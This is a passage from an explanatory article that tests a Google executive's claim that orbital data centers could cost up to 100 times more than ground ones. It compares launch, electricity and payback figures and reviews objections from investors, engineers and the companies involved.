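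TechRadar quotes Corio's advice to the industry: "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." It paraphrases her figure without a calculation or a date, so readers can't tell whether she meant today's prices or those of a mature industry. Free Press Journal's *Space-Based Data Centres Could Cost Up To 100 Times More* (2026) and the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *太空數據中心成本 「最高可達地面100倍 」* (2026) took the figure as the cost of building a data center. The Chinese business outlet 界面's *谷歌高管：太空数据中心成本最高或为地面设施100倍* (2026) applied it to costs in general and added that Corio expects maintenance and upgrades to be harder in orbit.

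Corio has worked at Google for a decade and leads the team that arranges power for its operations worldwide, according to the Milken Institute's *Amanda Peterson Corio*. She knows the ground side of the comparison well, but her job does not include designing satellites.

### Which comparison gives 100

One hundred times the cost of ground data centers is far too high an estimate for a fleet of orbital ones, even at today's launch prices. By JLL's figures, a ground data center with its AI hardware costs about $36,300 per kilowatt to build, so 100 times as much would be about $3.6 million per kilowatt. Launching the middle-weight satellite at Google's Falcon 9 price of $3,600 per kilogram would cost about $150,000 per kilowatt. For the total to reach $3.6 million, the satellite itself would have to cost about 70 times as much as the one that Nishball and colleagues priced for 2026, which was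 already very expensive.

The figure is believable for a prototype. A one-off satellite with 1 kilowatt of power, about as much as Google's has, would match it if building and launching the satellite cost $3.6 million. Launching a 200-kilogram satellite at SpaceX's advertised rideshare price would account for $1.4 million of that.

It could also be right if it compares the cost of launch with the cost of electricity, as an energy buyer naturally might. At $3,600 per kilogram, launching the satellites in Google's paper costs from 5 to nearly 240 times as much as the electricity they would replace.

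| What the comparison covers | Cost in orbit as a multiple of cost on the ground |
|---|---|
| Facility, launch and electricity, without chips (Barclays) | 3.2 |
| An hour of computing in 2026, with chips and failures (Nishball and colleagues) | 4.4 |
| Launch against electricity, Starlink V2 Mini | 5–26 |
| Launch against electricity, OneWeb satellite | 45–238 |
| Launch against electricity, four 100-kilowatt satellites on the 2029 flight | 45–90 |
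| A 1-kilowatt prototype that costs $3.6 million, against a ground data center | 100 |

The OneWeb satellite is a poor guide to AI satellites, though it gives a multiple of almost exactly 100 if electricity costs 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the average US commercial price. The 2029 flight is a better match. Its multiple of 90 in the table assumes that Google pays $167 million for the rocket, fills only half of it, and would pay the average industrial price for electricity on the ground. With cheaper electricity, the multiple would pass 100.

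Nobody outside Google knows whether Corio made this comparison. If she did, her figure describes launch prices in the 2020s and would shrink quickly as they fell. At $200 per kilogram, launching the middle-weight satellite would cost about 1.8 times as much as the electricity. **None of the full-cost models comes close to a 100-fold gap, at today's launch prices or at future ones.**

Corio's remark is also compatible with what Google's Suncatcher team has predicted. TechRadar reports that Travis Beals, who leads the project, told NPR on the day the prototype launched that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years. The earliest date would therefore be October 2031, several years before the mid-2030s date in Google's launch price projection.

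### How investors used the figure

Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when share prices fall), took Corio to mean that each gigawatt of computing in orbit would cost $5 trillion, or 100 times a ground cost of $50 billion, chips included. That is 29 times Wood Mackenzie's $170 billion, itself one of the highest published estimates for orbit. Chanos wrote that the gap between Corio's view and those of SpaceX's management and supporters "should give pause to anyone trying to model this business out." He had already argued in June that SpaceX was overvalued, 鲍 reported in *大空头”查诺斯：当前AI产业链存在巨大“财务不匹配*.

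TechRadar also describes a calculation by TIKR, an investment research site. SpaceX's chief financial officer had told investors in October that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates. TIKR calculated that if the capacity cost 100 times as much in orbit and earned the same rent, it would take up to a century to pay for itself. At ten times the cost it would take about a decade, which is still twice the five-year satellite lifetime used in most models.

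The same method gives a much better result with a realistic cost. Nishball and colleagues' 2026 figures imply that an orbital data center costs about three times as much to build and launch as one on the ground. At the rents SpaceX describes, an orbital data center that lost 9 percent of its capacity each year could pay for itself in about three and a half years, before it wore out, not counting operations or interest. A ground data center would earn far more on the same money, so orbit would appeal only to a company that could not build on the ground.

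Rents that high depend on a shortage of chips, and not everyone considers them typical. 鲍 reports that Chanos puts the pre-tax return from renting out AI chips at 5 to 8 percent a year. With returns that low on the ground, no operator could afford to pay three times as much in orbit.

Investors care because orbital computing supports part of SpaceX's market value, which TechRadar puts at roughly $1.8 trillion. Elon Musk has predicted that by around the end of 2028, SpaceX will probably be adding more computing in orbit each month than the world adds on the ground. But in its share prospectus, the company called the technology complex and unproven and warned that computing in orbit might never be a viable business. That warning is much more cautious than Musk's forecast, but it is weak evidence that the business will fail, because companies routinely list everything that could go wrong in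 a prospectus.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned 6.11 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025, so Corio had no obvious financial motive to exaggerate the cost of orbit. As head of energy, however, she has a professional interest in ground power.

### Whether the ground is running out of power

Corio, who spoke mainly about data centers on the ground, said the United States has enough power and that the real bottlenecks are permits and the studies utilities carry out before connecting a large customer. If she is right, the best argument for orbit, that data centers will run out of electricity, is weaker than its supporters claim.

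But difficulty getting permits is also an argument for orbit. Forethought lists lighter permitting and cheap energy among the main attractions of orbital data centers. This argument depends on whether solving the permitting problem on the ground would cost companies less than moving to orbit.

Corio said Google prepays for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states and posts restoration bonds, which guarantee money for restoring a site. Google has also stopped asking local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements. Corio blamed much of the local opposition on newer, less experienced developers.

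That explanation is too convenient for an established company. TechRadar points out that Oracle has met local resistance too, and the bans that several Ohio communities approved in November apply to every developer, however experienced. Still, a company can spend a great deal on winning over a town before orbit becomes cheaper. At three times the ground cost, a 100-megawatt data center in orbit would cost about $7 billion more to build, based on JLL's figures.

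### Objections to the Blue Origin booking

When Google announced the 2029 flight on 19 November, Reuters reported that high launch costs, engineering hurdles and limited satellite production could delay commercial use of orbital data centers for years. It attributed these concerns to unnamed experts and gave no figures.

The objection to launch costs matters for a commercial fleet but matters little to whether Google should buy this flight. Free Press Journal reports that Google expects capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026. The New Glenn launch would cost an estimated $83 million to $167 million, less than a thousandth of that.

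The engineering hurdles are the reason for the test. Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026) quotes Engadget's story on the booking, which says there are a couple of years left "to see if this whole project even works." The solar panels on the prototype in orbit can power only one of its four chips at a time, and TechRadar notes that a one-gigawatt data center on the ground draws about a million times as much power. The rack-scale satellites would be the first test of Google's cooling and power systems at a useful size.

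Limited satellite production could delay a fleet longer than launch prices do. SpaceX, by far the largest satellite maker, launched slightly more than 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025. If each had 28 kilowatts of solar panels, as Google estimates for a V2 Mini, they had about 85 megawatts in total. One gigawatt of computing would need about 1,700 megawatts of panels after the losses Turyshev describes, or 20 times as much. It would also need radiators and computers that Starlink satellites do not carry.

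Google built its prototype with Planet, which makes far fewer satellites than SpaceX. This hardly matters for a few satellites in 2029, but a fleet would need a new factory. Someone would have to pay for that factory before knowing whether launches would become cheap enough to put its satellites in orbit.

Google generally answers doubts about timing by saying it never promised quick results. Beals again called Suncatcher a long-term moonshot when announcing the booking, and had told Semafor a year earlier that "there's no certainty" with such projects. According to Fortune, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in December 2025 that he expected orbital data centers to be a normal way to build in "a decade or so", which also means around the mid-2030s.

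Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told NPR (2026) in April that when orbit will become cheaper is debatable, but that companies should work on it now. Planet earns money from that work, so Marshall has a financial interest in saying so. His argument is still reasonable, because a company that waited for launch prices to fall to $200 per kilogram before testing its first satellite would then need years to develop a fleet.

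### Objections that cheaper launch would not remove

Some critics doubt orbital computing for reasons other than launch prices. Free Press Journal repeats a warning from an expert in Ruwitch and Brumfiel's NPR story that tasks such as servicing hardware become 10 or perhaps 100 times more expensive and complicated in orbit. That may well be true of repairs, but Google's answer is to launch spare chips instead. Even replacing the lost work with extra satellites would take only about a quarter more of them at Forethought's failure rate.

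Chanos made a similar point about repairs in June and called heat and protection from radiation the largest costs in space. Paul Kostek, of the engineering society IEEE, told Live Science that cooling is an advantage of orbital data centers because they can radiate heat away instead of using water. Saving water does not reduce the cost of the radiators, however.

Cheaper launch would help with both problems, because engineers usually address each by adding mass. The middle-weight satellite's cooling equipment and shielding weigh about 1.5 tonnes, which would cost $4.6 million to launch at $3,000 per kilogram but about $300,000 at $200 per kilogram. The operator would still have to buy the equipment, which would have to work for years without a technician.

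In *Elon's Space Data Centers Don't Add Up. Space Power Does*, an interview by Bronsdon (2026), Richard Campbell called communication the showstopper for AI data centers in orbit. He thinks the numbers do work for the older idea of collecting solar power in space for use on Earth.

The communication problem is more serious for some jobs than for others. Training a large model across many satellites requires faster links between them than anyone has demonstrated in orbit. A rack-scale satellite, which holds a whole rack of chips, could run many trained models on its own and would then need to exchange data only with the ground.

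Sending text to the ground takes very little capacity. A satellite producing a million words a second would send about 50 megabits per second, and relaying that at one cent per gigabyte would cost about $1,900 a year. Video or scientific data could require thousands of times as much capacity, and in Turyshev's example, relaying data costs more than is saved on electricity, however cheap the launch is.
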